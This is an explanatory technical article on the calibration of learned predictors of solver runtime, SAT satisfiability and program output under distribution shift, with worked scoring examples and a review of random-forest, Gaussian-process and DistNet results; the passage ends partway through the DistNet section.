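# Calibration of learned predictors of runtime, satisfiability and program output under distribution shift

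## What is predicted and what calibration means

A learned predictor of a computation is a statistical model, fitted to past computations, that estimates the result or cost of a new one without running it. It can estimate how many minutes a solver will need, whether a logical formula has a solution, or what a short program will print. The estimate takes a moment, while the computation may take hours, but the estimate can be wrong, so most predictors attach a confidence to it. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is always relative to a particular population of problems. It can be lost under distribution shift, which is a difference between the problems used to train or calibrate a predictor and those it is later used on.

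### Three prediction tasks

A Boolean formula combines variables, each of which is true or false, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, give the example (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). Each bracketed part is a clause, and each variable or negated variable inside it is a literal. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. In this example, six of the eight possible assignments do so, all except the two that give every variable the same value. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) is unsatisfiable because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false.

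A SAT solver determines whether a formula is satisfiable by search. It typically tries values for the variables, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers handle some practical formulas with millions of variables, though no known method is fast on every formula. A satisfiability classifier predicts the answer without the conventional search. Selsam and colleagues drew formulas from a chosen distribution, labelled each one with an existing solver, and trained a neural network to predict the label from the formula. For the three-variable example above, a good classifier would output a probability of satisfiability close to 1.

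Search times differ enormously even between formulas of equal size, so runtime is worth predicting too. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) call a regression model that does this an empirical performance model. A fast program computes features of the instance (the specific problem to be solved), such as its number of clauses per variable; Hutter and colleagues assembled 138 features for SAT. The model turns these features into a probability distribution over runtime, usually on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that for a formula with 500 variables and 2,100 clauses it outputs a normal distribution over log₁₀ seconds with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The median prediction is then about 32 seconds, and the central 95% runs from about 3 seconds to 5 minutes. The spread of the distribution expresses the model's confidence. Training data often include censored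 runs, which the experimenter stopped at a time limit, so the true runtime is known only to be longer.

Output prediction concerns programs such as this one, in the language Python:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 8):
    if i % 3 != 0:
        total = total + i
print(total)
```

A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 7, except 3 and 6, prints 19. A language model, a neural network that generates text, can take the program as input and produce "19" without running it. The model's confidence might be the probability it assigns to those characters, or a percentage it writes on request.

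The formula and the program each have one fixed answer, but a probability can still express the uncertainty of a predictor that has not computed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes not knowing a program's input from not knowing what a known program will output, such as the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π. Reasoning alone can remove the second kind of uncertainty, but ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that a fully coherent assignment must give probability 1 to every true statement about a computation's output, even before anyone has run it. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts from a bet on whether 7614829, seen on a licence plate, is prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime, and checking that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it raises the chance to about 24%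 (Kosoy rounds on the way and gets 22%). The 24% is the share of primes among numbers of about this size that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide, not a frequency for this number alone, which is composite (271 × 28099). Kosoy generalizes the test by fixing a distribution over instances. Among the instances that receive a probability between a and b, the share whose answer is "yes" should also lie between a and b.

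### Calibration, discrimination and the scores that mix them

A yes-or-no predictor f is calibrated if P(Y = yes | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that it outputs, where X is a random instance and Y its answer. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. When there are more than two possible answers, calibration has several definitions. The strictest requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies, while confidence calibration requires only that the top answer be right as often as its probability implies. This weaker definition suits program outputs, because nobody can check a probability for every string a program might print.

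Discrimination is distinct from calibration and measures how well the confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but may ruin calibration.

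For a quantity such as runtime, a prediction often takes the form of an interval. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. If an analyst issues 90% intervals for 200 runs and 164 of them contain the measured runtime, coverage is 82%, short of the target. Conformal prediction, a method that builds intervals from past errors, guarantees a chosen coverage under conditions that a shift can break. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from one millisecond to one year will contain almost any runtime. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reviews the widely accepted principle, due to Gneiting and colleagues, that a good forecaster maximizes sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness can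 be calculated from the predictions alone, while calculating coverage, calibration or discrimination also requires the outcomes.

The Brier score and log loss are common scores that reflect both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Brier's original version sums over both classes and is twice as large, so published values are comparable only if they use the same version. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to what actually happened. Giving a probability of 1% to something that then occurs produces a loss of 4.6, and giving it zero produces an infinite loss, whereas (p − o)² never exceeds 1. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize the expected score.

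Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it contains.

Suppose a language model predicts the output of ten programs. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right. At 90%, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. The answers at 90% confidence are 80% accurate, a gap of 0.10, and those at 60% are 40% accurate, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. The table compares these scores with those the model would get if it gave the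 same ten answers different confidences. Accuracy is 60% in every case.

| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% on the same two groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.291 | 0.790 | 1.00 |

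Changing the 90% confidences to 80% and the 60% confidences to 40% removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. A flat 60% is just as well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, warn about this weakness of ECE. They compare the Brier score with that of a predictor that always gives the base rate r, which is r(1 − r), or 0.24 here. The relative improvement is called the skill score, and for the original confidences it is (0.24 − 0.225)/0.24, about 0.06. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The 95%/85% row has the opposite fault, since it ranks the answers perfectly but is grossly overconfident on the wrong ones. Its ECE also depends on the bins. A single bin for everything above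 50% would lower it from 0.37 to 0.31, because underconfidence on the right answers would cancel some of the overconfidence on the wrong ones.

The score exactly equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the base-rate predictor. For the original ten confidences, the Brier score is 0.225 = 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration of 0.025. The discrimination of 0.040 is how much the two confidence levels, once corrected, improve on the base rate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Murphy (1973) with this kind of partition and Bröcker (2009) with extending it to every proper score.

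*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows how reporting calibration error alone can mislead. Gupta and Ramdas had found that one recalibration method for image classifiers performed best by that measure. Resin reran the comparison with the full decomposition. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, the method cut average miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point), but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128 and accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. The same arithmetic applies to predictors for solvers, which can have a low ECE even after losing most of their value.

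### Random seeds and limited training data

Many solvers make random choices during their search, determined by a number called the seed. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, note that runtimes on a single instance often vary by orders of magnitude. They ran each algorithm with 100 seeds per instance to measure its runtime distribution, which is the distribution of runtimes on one instance across seeds. Suppose that on some instance this distribution is exponential with a mean of 100 seconds. Then one run in ten finishes within 11 seconds and one in ten takes more than 230. Even a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly could not narrow that range.

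Limited training data add a separate source of uncertainty. A handful of similar instances may not be enough to determine whether the mean runtime is 50 seconds or 500. For runtime prediction, *Bayes DistNet* (Tuero and Buro, 2021) uses the standard terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for the part that no amount of data reduces and "epistemic uncertainty" for the part that comes from limited data or knowledge.

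Whether a formula is satisfiable depends only on the formula, not on a random seed. Silva Filho and colleagues note that the irreducible part of the loss is zero exactly when the inputs determine the label. A classifier that uses summary features can still face two formulas with identical features and different answers. More training formulas will not separate them, but richer features or running a solver would. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on what the predictor receives as input. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, describe an ongoing dispute over whether this distinction is meaningful, and derive measures of uncertainty that change with the data, the model's capacity and the available computation.

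More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example with two regions of inputs. All training examples come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. After a million training examples, the uncertainty about region 1 is still one full bit, but a single labelled example from region 1 removes it. If labels in region 1 disagree with the hidden bit 10% of the time, one example is no longer enough, but Young's upper bound on the remaining uncertainty is multiplied by 0.6 with each new example from that region. A new instance family, meaning a set of instances from one source or generator, can be like region 1. If the training families carry no information about how the new family behaves, adding more instances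 from them does not help, but a few solved instances from the new family might.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of instances changes but the relation between instance and answer stays the same. For example, a classifier might train on random 3-SAT formulas, where every clause has three randomly chosen literals, and then receive formulas that encode graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Satisfiability has the same definition in both families, but the patterns that the classifier learned to associate with it in random 3-SAT may not predict it in the graph-colouring formulas.

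Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the usual assumption that the instances within each class look as they did before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent for weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain and not the reverse. A formula likewise determines its own satisfiability, but label shift still arises if somebody selects instances by their answers. Selsam and colleagues generated their random formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, which fixes the base rate at 50%. If a test set drew 80% of its formulas from the same satisfiable pool and 20% from the unsatisfiable one, a classifier calibrated on the even mix would predict probabilities of satisfiability that are too low, so formulas scored at 70% would turn out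 satisfiable about 90% of the time. Such predictions are simple to correct when the change in base rate is known.

The relation between instance and answer can also change, which is called concept shift. A new solver version or a faster machine gives the same formula a different runtime. If every run takes half as long, an old model's predictions are all too high by a factor of two, however wide its predicted distributions are. A program's output can change with the language version, as when `print(7/2)` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. A complete formula determines its own satisfiability, but the relation between satisfiability and a few summary features can still change. For example, a ratio of four clauses per variable may indicate a satisfiable formula in one family and an unsatisfiable one in another.

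A new family can make these categories hard to apply. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the old and new data cover different regions of the input space. If no earlier instance resembles the new ones, there is no earlier relation between input and outcome to compare with.

### One classifier, two families

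Calibration can fail under covariate shift even when the classifier's accuracy on each family stays the same. Suppose a satisfiability classifier gives every answer 70% confidence, and its instances come from two equally common families, A and B. It is right on 90% of A and 50% of B. Its accuracy over the mixture is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. It is underconfident by 20 points on A alone and overconfident by 20 points on B alone. If the mixture changes to four-fifths A, accuracy rises to 82% while confidence stays at 70%.

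On the even mixture, the constant 70% prediction has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A predictor that stated 90% on A and 50% on B would score 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error, and replacing 70% with another single value cannot remove it. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the general form of this quantity, which they call grouping loss. It is the loss from giving one score to cases whose true probabilities differ, and a constant score is the extreme case. In one of their illustrations, a calibrated classifier gives 0.7 to instances from two regions, one with a true frequency of 0.6 and the other 0.8. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably under distribution shift.

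Multicalibration, a stronger requirement, rules out the discrepancy between A and B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2017) define it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as approximate calibration on every subgroup in a chosen collection as well as on the whole population. Their starting example is a predictor that is calibrated overall because it outputs 1/2 for everyone in a population where half the true values are 1 and half are 0. A classifier that is calibrated on A and on B separately stays calibrated when their proportions change. Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on a family C that was absent from the training population.

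## Error bars from ensembles and Gaussian processes in runtime models

An empirical performance model predicts a distribution over runtimes, and the width of that distribution serves as its error bar. Hutter and colleagues computed these widths for random forests and Gaussian processes. A forest's width comes from the disagreement among its trees and the scatter of training runtimes within each tree. A Gaussian process's width depends on how far the new instance lies from the training instances. On a new instance family, a forest's error bars can stay narrow even when its predictions are badly wrong. A Gaussian process's error bars usually widen, but they may still be too narrow.

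### From an instance to a predicted distribution

To build a table of training data for their models, Hutter and colleagues ran each solver on every instance of a set, stopped any run that reached one hour, and recorded the runtime with the instance's features. For SAT, they first simplified each formula with a standard preprocessor, then computed most of the 138 features on the simplified formula. Some features are counts and ratios, such as the numbers of clauses and variables and the balance of positive to negative literals. Others summarize graphs of the connections between variables and clauses. Probing features come from running a solver for about two seconds and recording, for example, how many new clauses it derives from contradictions. Twelve timing features record how long the other features took to compute.

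The full feature set can be slow to compute. On industrial formulas from SAT competitions, it took 231 seconds per instance on average, while Minisat, the solver being modelled, averaged 1,146 seconds. A subset that took 24 seconds was nearly as accurate.

The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the runtime because raw runtimes range from hundredths of a second to the one-hour limit. A typical error of 0.47 on this scale, for example, means that predictions are off by a factor of about three.

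Before fitting, Hutter and colleagues dropped every feature that was constant across the training instances and rescaled the others to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They replaced missing values, such as those from feature computations that timed out, with zero, the training average. These steps are harmless when new instances resemble old ones, but they can hide how a new family of instances differs. If the family differs from the training set only in a dropped feature, none of the model's inputs reflect the difference. If the new formulas are so large that feature computations time out, the filled-in averages make them look more like the training instances than they are.

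The last step is a regression from the rescaled features to the mean and variance of a normal distribution over log runtime.

### The variance of a random forest

A regression tree sorts instances by a series of threshold tests, such as whether a formula has more than 4.1 clauses per variable. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds the training instances that followed that path. The tree's prediction for a new instance is the mean log runtime of the training instances in the leaf it reaches.

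A random forest averages many such trees, each grown with some randomness. Hutter and colleagues used ten. Every tree saw the whole training set, but each split could choose only from a random half of the features. They also stored the variance of the log runtimes in each leaf, rounding it up to at least 0.01 so that a leaf with few instances would not claim certainty. If tree b gives mean μ_b and variance σ_b², the forest of B trees gives

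μ = (1/B) Σ μ_b

σ² = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + [(1/B) Σ μ_b² − μ²]

The first term of σ² is the average variance within leaves. The bracketed term is the variance of the trees' means, so it grows as the trees' predictions diverge.

Suppose three trees send a formula to leaves with means 1, 2 and 3 in log₁₀ seconds (10, 100 and 1,000 seconds), and every leaf has variance 0.1. The forest's mean is 2. The average leaf variance is 0.1, and the variance of the means is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 − 4 = 0.667. The total variance is 0.767, so the standard deviation is 0.88, and the central 95% of the normal distribution runs from about 2 seconds to 87 minutes. If all three trees had predicted 2, only the leaf variance would remain, so the standard deviation would be 0.32 and the interval would run from 24 seconds to 7 minutes.

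### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the log runtimes of all instances, old and new, as jointly normal, with stronger correlations between instances whose features are more alike. A function called the kernel sets the correlation. The usual choice, which Hutter and colleagues also used for numerical features, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ λ_l (x_l − x′_l)²)

where x_l is the l-th feature of instance x. The kernel equals 1 for identical instances and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each λ_l controls how much a difference in that feature counts, and the fitting procedure chooses these values from the training data.

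For a new instance x\*, let k\* be the list of its kernel values with the n training instances, K the n × n table of kernel values among those instances, y their log runtimes and s² the variance of the noise in each measurement. The prediction has

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) + s² − k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k\*

The variance is 1 + s² before any data, and it falls more when the training instances closely resemble the new one. The measured runtimes y do not appear in the variance formula, so they affect the error bars only through the fitted values of λ and s².

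Suppose, for example, that the only training instance took 100 seconds, so y = 2, and that s² = 0.1. For a new instance with kernel value 1 (identical features), the mean is 2/1.1 = 1.82 and the variance is 1.1 − 1/1.1 = 0.19. At a kernel value of 0.5, the mean is 0.91 and the variance is 0.87. At 0, the training instance has no effect on the prediction, so the mean is 0, or one second, and the variance is 1.1. Modellers often subtract the average log runtime before fitting, in which case the prediction returns to that average instead of one second.

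Exact Gaussian process computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, so Hutter and colleagues used an approximation called the projected process, which represents the training data through a random subset of 300 instances. Its variance also returns to the prior value when all the kernel values approach zero.

### Far from the training data

For example, a forest might be trained on formulas with 100 to 1,000 variables, with the number of variables as its only feature. If one tree's highest threshold is near 900, a formula with 1,000 variables and one with a million reach the same leaf and receive the same prediction. The other trees also send the million-variable formula to the leaf that holds the largest training formulas, so their predictions are likely to be similar, and σ² stays small.

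Hutter and colleagues placed each split threshold in their random forest at a random point between the two neighbouring training values, instead of halfway. They note that this makes the variance grow with distance from observed data. This holds in a gap between training instances, where different trees have different thresholds. Beyond a feature's largest training value there are no thresholds, so increasing the feature further does not change the variance. With many features, a new family may also combine familiar feature values in unfamiliar ways. One tree may then route an instance by its size and another by its graph structure, and the difference between their predictions widens the error bar.

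A forest's mean is also an average of observed runtimes, so it can never exceed the longest runtime in the training set. Linear models have no such limit and can predict runtimes that are far too long. On one varied set of instances, a linear model in the study by Hutter and colleagues made predictions so extreme that its typical error in log₁₀ runtime was 270 million.

A Gaussian process with the kernel above has wide error bars far from the data if it measures distance in the right features. Suppose a new family lies 10 standard deviations outside the training set in one feature and matches it in all others. If λ for that feature is 0.1, the kernel value is exp(−10), or nearly zero, and the variance returns to its starting value. But if the feature made no difference to runtime in the training families, fitting may have set λ to 0.001. The kernel value is then exp(−0.1), or 0.90, and the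 new instance is treated as nearly identical to the old ones.

Even if a prediction returns fully to the starting distribution, that distribution may not fit a new family, because its centre and width come from the old families. Published runtime statistics allow a rough check. *Online Appendix for AIJ Article "Algorithm Runtime Prediction"* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2013) lists the spread of Minisat's runtimes on two verification sets. No formula in the software verification set took longer than 5.4 seconds, but a quarter of those in the hardware verification set took about two minutes or more, and at least a tenth reached the one-hour limit.

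Hutter and colleagues did not train models on the software formulas and test them on the hardware ones. If they had, a forest could not have predicted more than 5.4 seconds for any formula, so it would have been too low by a factor of more than 600 on every formula that reached the time limit. A Gaussian process that fell back on the average and spread of the software runtimes (−0.6 and 0.9 in log₁₀ seconds) would have given a 95% interval from 4 milliseconds to 15 seconds. At least a quarter of the hardware formulas took longer than 15 seconds, so the interval's coverage could not have exceeded 75%.

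Error bars that are too narrow can still distinguish risky predictions from safe ones if the variance is consistently larger on unfamiliar instances.

### What Hutter and colleagues measured

Hutter and colleagues compared six kinds of model on 11 algorithms and what they counted as 35 instance distributions. Each of the 35 pairs one solver with one set of instances, and there are 17 different sets. The sets include instances of SAT, mixed integer programming (MIP) and the travelling salesperson problem (TSP). In MIP, a solver optimizes a linear objective with some variables restricted to whole numbers. TSP is the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of points. The comparison used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the instances at random into ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine.

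Random forests were the best overall. On a mixture of SAT competition formulas, Minisat's runtimes varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and the forest's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.47, the factor of three mentioned above. An earlier linear model was less accurate, usually right to within a factor of ten, but that was enough for SATzilla, a program that picks a solver for each formula, to win five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions.

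The article reports only the accuracy of the mean predictions. It leaves the confidence values to the online appendix and describes those results as qualitatively similar. The appendix scores each predicted distribution by its log likelihood, the logarithm of the density it gave to the measured runtime, so higher is better. The published values are consistent with a per-instance average in natural logarithms. Forests scored higher than the approximate Gaussian process on 34 of the 35 pairings.

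To make the scores easier to interpret, the table compares each model's log likelihood with the one it would have if it gave every prediction the same standard deviation, equal to its RMSE. This constant-width score is −0.92 − ln(RMSE) − 0.5, calculated from the published errors.

| Solver and instances | Gaussian process: RMSE | Score | Constant-width score | Forest: RMSE | Score | Constant-width score |
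|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat, SAT competition mixture | 0.92 | −4.78 | −1.34 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −0.66 |
| CPLEX, combinatorial auctions (MIP) | 0.38 | −8.52 | −0.45 | 0.42 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
| LK-H, random points (TSP) | 0.61 | −46.04 | −0.92 | 0.67 | −1.16 | −1.02 |
| Gurobi, varied public MIP instances | 1.26 | −18.09 | −1.65 | 1.17 | −2.36 | −1.58 |
| CPLEX, woodpecker conservation (MIP) | 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.49 |

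On the auction and random TSP instances, the Gaussian process was the more accurate model but had by far the worse score. If it had used the same standard deviation for every TSP instance, its score of −46 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.06, a tenth of its actual error. So it was badly overconfident even without distribution shift, on held-out instances from the same generator as its training data. Conformal correction can fix this kind of overconfidence on instances like those in the training data.

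The forest scored better than the Gaussian process, but its results were mixed. On the competition formulas it beat the constant-width score, so its variances distinguished easier predictions from harder ones. On the auction and TSP instances its variances were no better than a constant width. With Gurobi on the varied MIP set it scored well below the constant width, which suggests it was overconfident on some instances. On the woodpecker instances it was underconfident, with a score equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.3 when its typical error was 0.02.

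Hutter and colleagues found that the Gaussian process scored close to the forest when the problem instance stayed fixed and only the solver's parameter settings varied. On an instance from a MIP set about wildlife corridors, for example, the Gaussian process scored −0.82 and the forest −0.76. The Gaussian process was extremely overconfident when it had to generalize from some instances to others.

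Like log loss, log likelihood does not measure calibration alone. The appendix does not report how often these models' intervals contained the measured runtime on held-out instances.

### Single sources and mixtures

Several of the sets are unions of others, so the next table compares a single model trained on the union with separate models for each source. The figure for the separate models combines their published errors, weighted by the number of instances.

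| Union of sources | Forest: separate models | Forest: one model | Gaussian process: separate models | Gaussian process: one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat: industrial, handmade and random formulas | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Minisat: software and hardware verification | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| CPLEX: wildlife corridors, auctions and woodpeckers | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Mixing the sources barely increased the forest's error. The Gaussian process's error rose much more on the SAT formulas, doubling on the verification union. Hutter and colleagues think the forest does well on varied data because it can model different parts of the feature space separately, whereas in the other models distant instances influence the fit. The limit of 300 representative instances may also have hurt the Gaussian process, since the same number had to cover more sources.

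These results concern mixtures whose sources all appear in the training data, which a random split almost guarantees. Held-out instances can also closely resemble training instances. The woodpecker set's 1,980 instances are 20 random variations on each of 99 combinations of a budget and one of nine maps. In ten-fold cross-validation, an average held-out instance has about 17 variations of the same map and budget in the training data. Errors of 5% are impressive under those conditions, but they do not show how the model would perform on a new map.

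Splitting the data by source would answer that question. One could train the model on eight maps and test it on the ninth, or train it on industrial and handmade formulas and test it on random ones. The published accuracy on the unions does not show how well the model would do on such a test, because a forest that models each source separately has no model for a source missing from its training data.

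### Leaving out a whole family

Black-box optimization, in which an algorithm searches for the minimum of a function it can only evaluate at chosen points, offers more direct evidence. The most common test collection, BBOB, has several transformed versions of each function. Researchers train models to predict how well an algorithm will do on a function from its landscape features, which are statistics computed from sampled values.

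*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes the possible train-test splits. Leave-one-instance-out testing withholds one version of every function, so each test case has closely related cases in the training set. Leave-one-problem-out testing withholds all versions of a function. Random ten-fold splits, which Hutter and colleagues used, are the usual choice for algorithm selection on combinatorial problems such as SAT.

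The split between training and test data greatly affects accuracy. *RF+clust for Leave-One-Problem-Out Performance Prediction* (2023) cites earlier work in which accuracy on BBOB dropped significantly when the training data contained no version of the test function. The paper's modified random forest outperformed an ordinary one in several cases.

Predicting performance on a different collection of problems is harder still. *Sensitivity Analysis of RF+clust for Leave-one-problem-out Performance Prediction* (2023) summarizes two studies from 2022. Škvorc and colleagues found that a model trained on BBOB predicted poorly on artificially generated problems. The other study found poor predictions both from BBOB to the problem collection in Nevergrad, an optimization library, and from Nevergrad to BBOB, even though the models used features from the points the algorithm visited during its own run.

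Nikolikj, Vermetten and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Generalizability of a Performance Predictive Model*, asked whether landscape features alone could predict where a model would fail. They grouped the problems in BBOB and in four collections from CEC, an annual competition, into 13 clusters using 64 such features. They then profiled each collection by the share of its problems in each cluster and compared the profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no cluster in common.

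The profiles differed sharply. Nearly half of BBOB fell into a single cluster that contained no CEC problems. Calculated from the published shares, the similarity is 0.93 between CEC 2014 and CEC 2017, and 0.10 between BBOB and CEC 2014. Nikolikj and colleagues then trained a random forest on each collection and tested it on the others. Each forest predicted the quality of the solution that CMA-ES, a widely used optimizer, found within a fixed budget. The forest trained on BBOB had larger errors on every CEC collection. The one trained on CEC 2017 did well on the other CEC collections but worse on BBOB.

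The forest trained on CEC 2013 did not fit the pattern. It had similar errors on all the collections, including BBOB, although CEC 2013's profile was about as far from BBOB's as the other collections' profiles were (a similarity of 0.11). Nikolikj and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the features and that an algorithm may perform differently on problems with similar features. The second limitation is concept shift, which comparing features cannot detect.

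In their second experiment, they varied coverage more deliberately. They generated new problems by blending pairs of BBOB functions and selected five collections of about 110 problems each, all spread in similar proportions over four clusters. Forests trained on any one of these collections transferred well to the other four. A sixth forest, trained on problems from only one cluster, did worse on all five collections. For one CMA-ES variant, its median absolute error was 0.24 to 0.26, while the first five forests had errors of 0.03 to 0.08 on their own training data and only slightly higher errors on the other collections. The sixth training set was drawn from the five test collections, so some test problems may also have been in the training data, in which case the reported errors understate how poorly the sixth forest does on new problems.

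Nikolikj and colleagues reported accuracy without error bars, so their results show that predictions get worse on uncovered problems, but not whether a forest's variance would have given any warning. Their cluster profiles could provide a separate warning, because a new family that falls mostly into clusters without training instances is unfamiliar whether or not the trees agree about it. The results apply to SAT or MIP runtimes only by analogy, since the study predicted solution quality and used different features.

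More recent work suggests that differences between families remain large. *MetaBox-v2* (2025) tests learned optimizers, which, like performance predictors, train on a set of benchmark problems. On four collections of problems outside the training distribution, classical algorithms were robust, while the results of almost all the learned optimizers fluctuated. One learned optimizer that had done well on familiar problems did badly on a protein collection.

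Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, used a coding agent to write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 formula families. The agent saw 80% of each family's formulas, and the solver was tested on the other 20%. On 64% of the families, the specialized solver matched or beat the best of four past competition winners. On 14%, it was at least 100 times faster, even counting the time to check its answers. One of these solvers recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable with a counting argument instead of a general search.

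Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred specialist solvers into a general solver that won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. They did not test runtime prediction, but solvers like this would make runtimes harder to predict across families. Their runtime depends heavily on whether they recognize a formula's family, so a model trained only on recognized families would be trained mostly on short runs. For a formula from an unrecognized family, a forest could not predict a runtime longer than the longest of those runs.

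## Predicting whole runtime distributions from finished and unfinished runs

Neural networks can estimate a randomized solver's whole runtime distribution on a new instance from the instance's features, and they can learn from both finished and unfinished (censored) runs. They assume a type of distribution, such as the lognormal. If runtimes in a new instance family follow a different type of distribution, or a time limit kept the hardest instances out of the training data, the prediction can be badly wrong, especially about long runs.

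### Why the mean is not enough

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran a randomized backtracking solver 10,000 times on a single puzzle, completing a partly filled 11 × 11 table so that every symbol appears once in each row and column. The median run needed one backtrack, but 0.5% of runs were unfinished after 100,000, and these alone bring the mean to at least 500. The sample average kept jumping as the number of runs grew. On a school timetabling formula, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million.

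Gomes and colleagues describe such runtimes with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which

P(T > t) ≈ C t^(−α), with 0 < α < 2

for large t. This probability falls much more slowly than an exponential one, and for α ≤ 1 the mean is infinite. A solver that searches a finite space must stop eventually, so the formula can hold only over a range of runtimes, but that range may extend past any practical time limit.

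Mean runtimes can be misleading even without heavy tails. Suppose two solvers both have a mean of 100 seconds, but A always takes 100 seconds, while B takes 1 second in nine runs out of ten and 991 seconds in the tenth. With a 50-second limit, A never finishes and B usually does, but with a 500-second limit, A always finishes and B fails one time in ten. Variation between runs also affects published rankings. Hurley and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction*, showed that the top three solvers of the 2014 SAT Competition could have finished in any order.

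### DistNet

Eggensperger and colleagues built DistNet, a network that predicts runtime distributions. It has one input per instance feature, two hidden layers of 16 units, and one output per parameter of a chosen type of distribution. They chose the type by fitting normal, lognormal, exponential and inverse Gaussian distributions to the measured runtimes of each instance. The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the runtime is normally distributed, fitted best or tied for best on all seven of their datasets.

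A lognormal distribution has two parameters, its median s and the standard deviation σ of the runtime's natural logarithm. If DistNet outputs s = 100 seconds and σ = 1, it predicts that one run in ten will finish within 28 seconds and one in ten will take more than 360 seconds. The predicted mean is 165 seconds.

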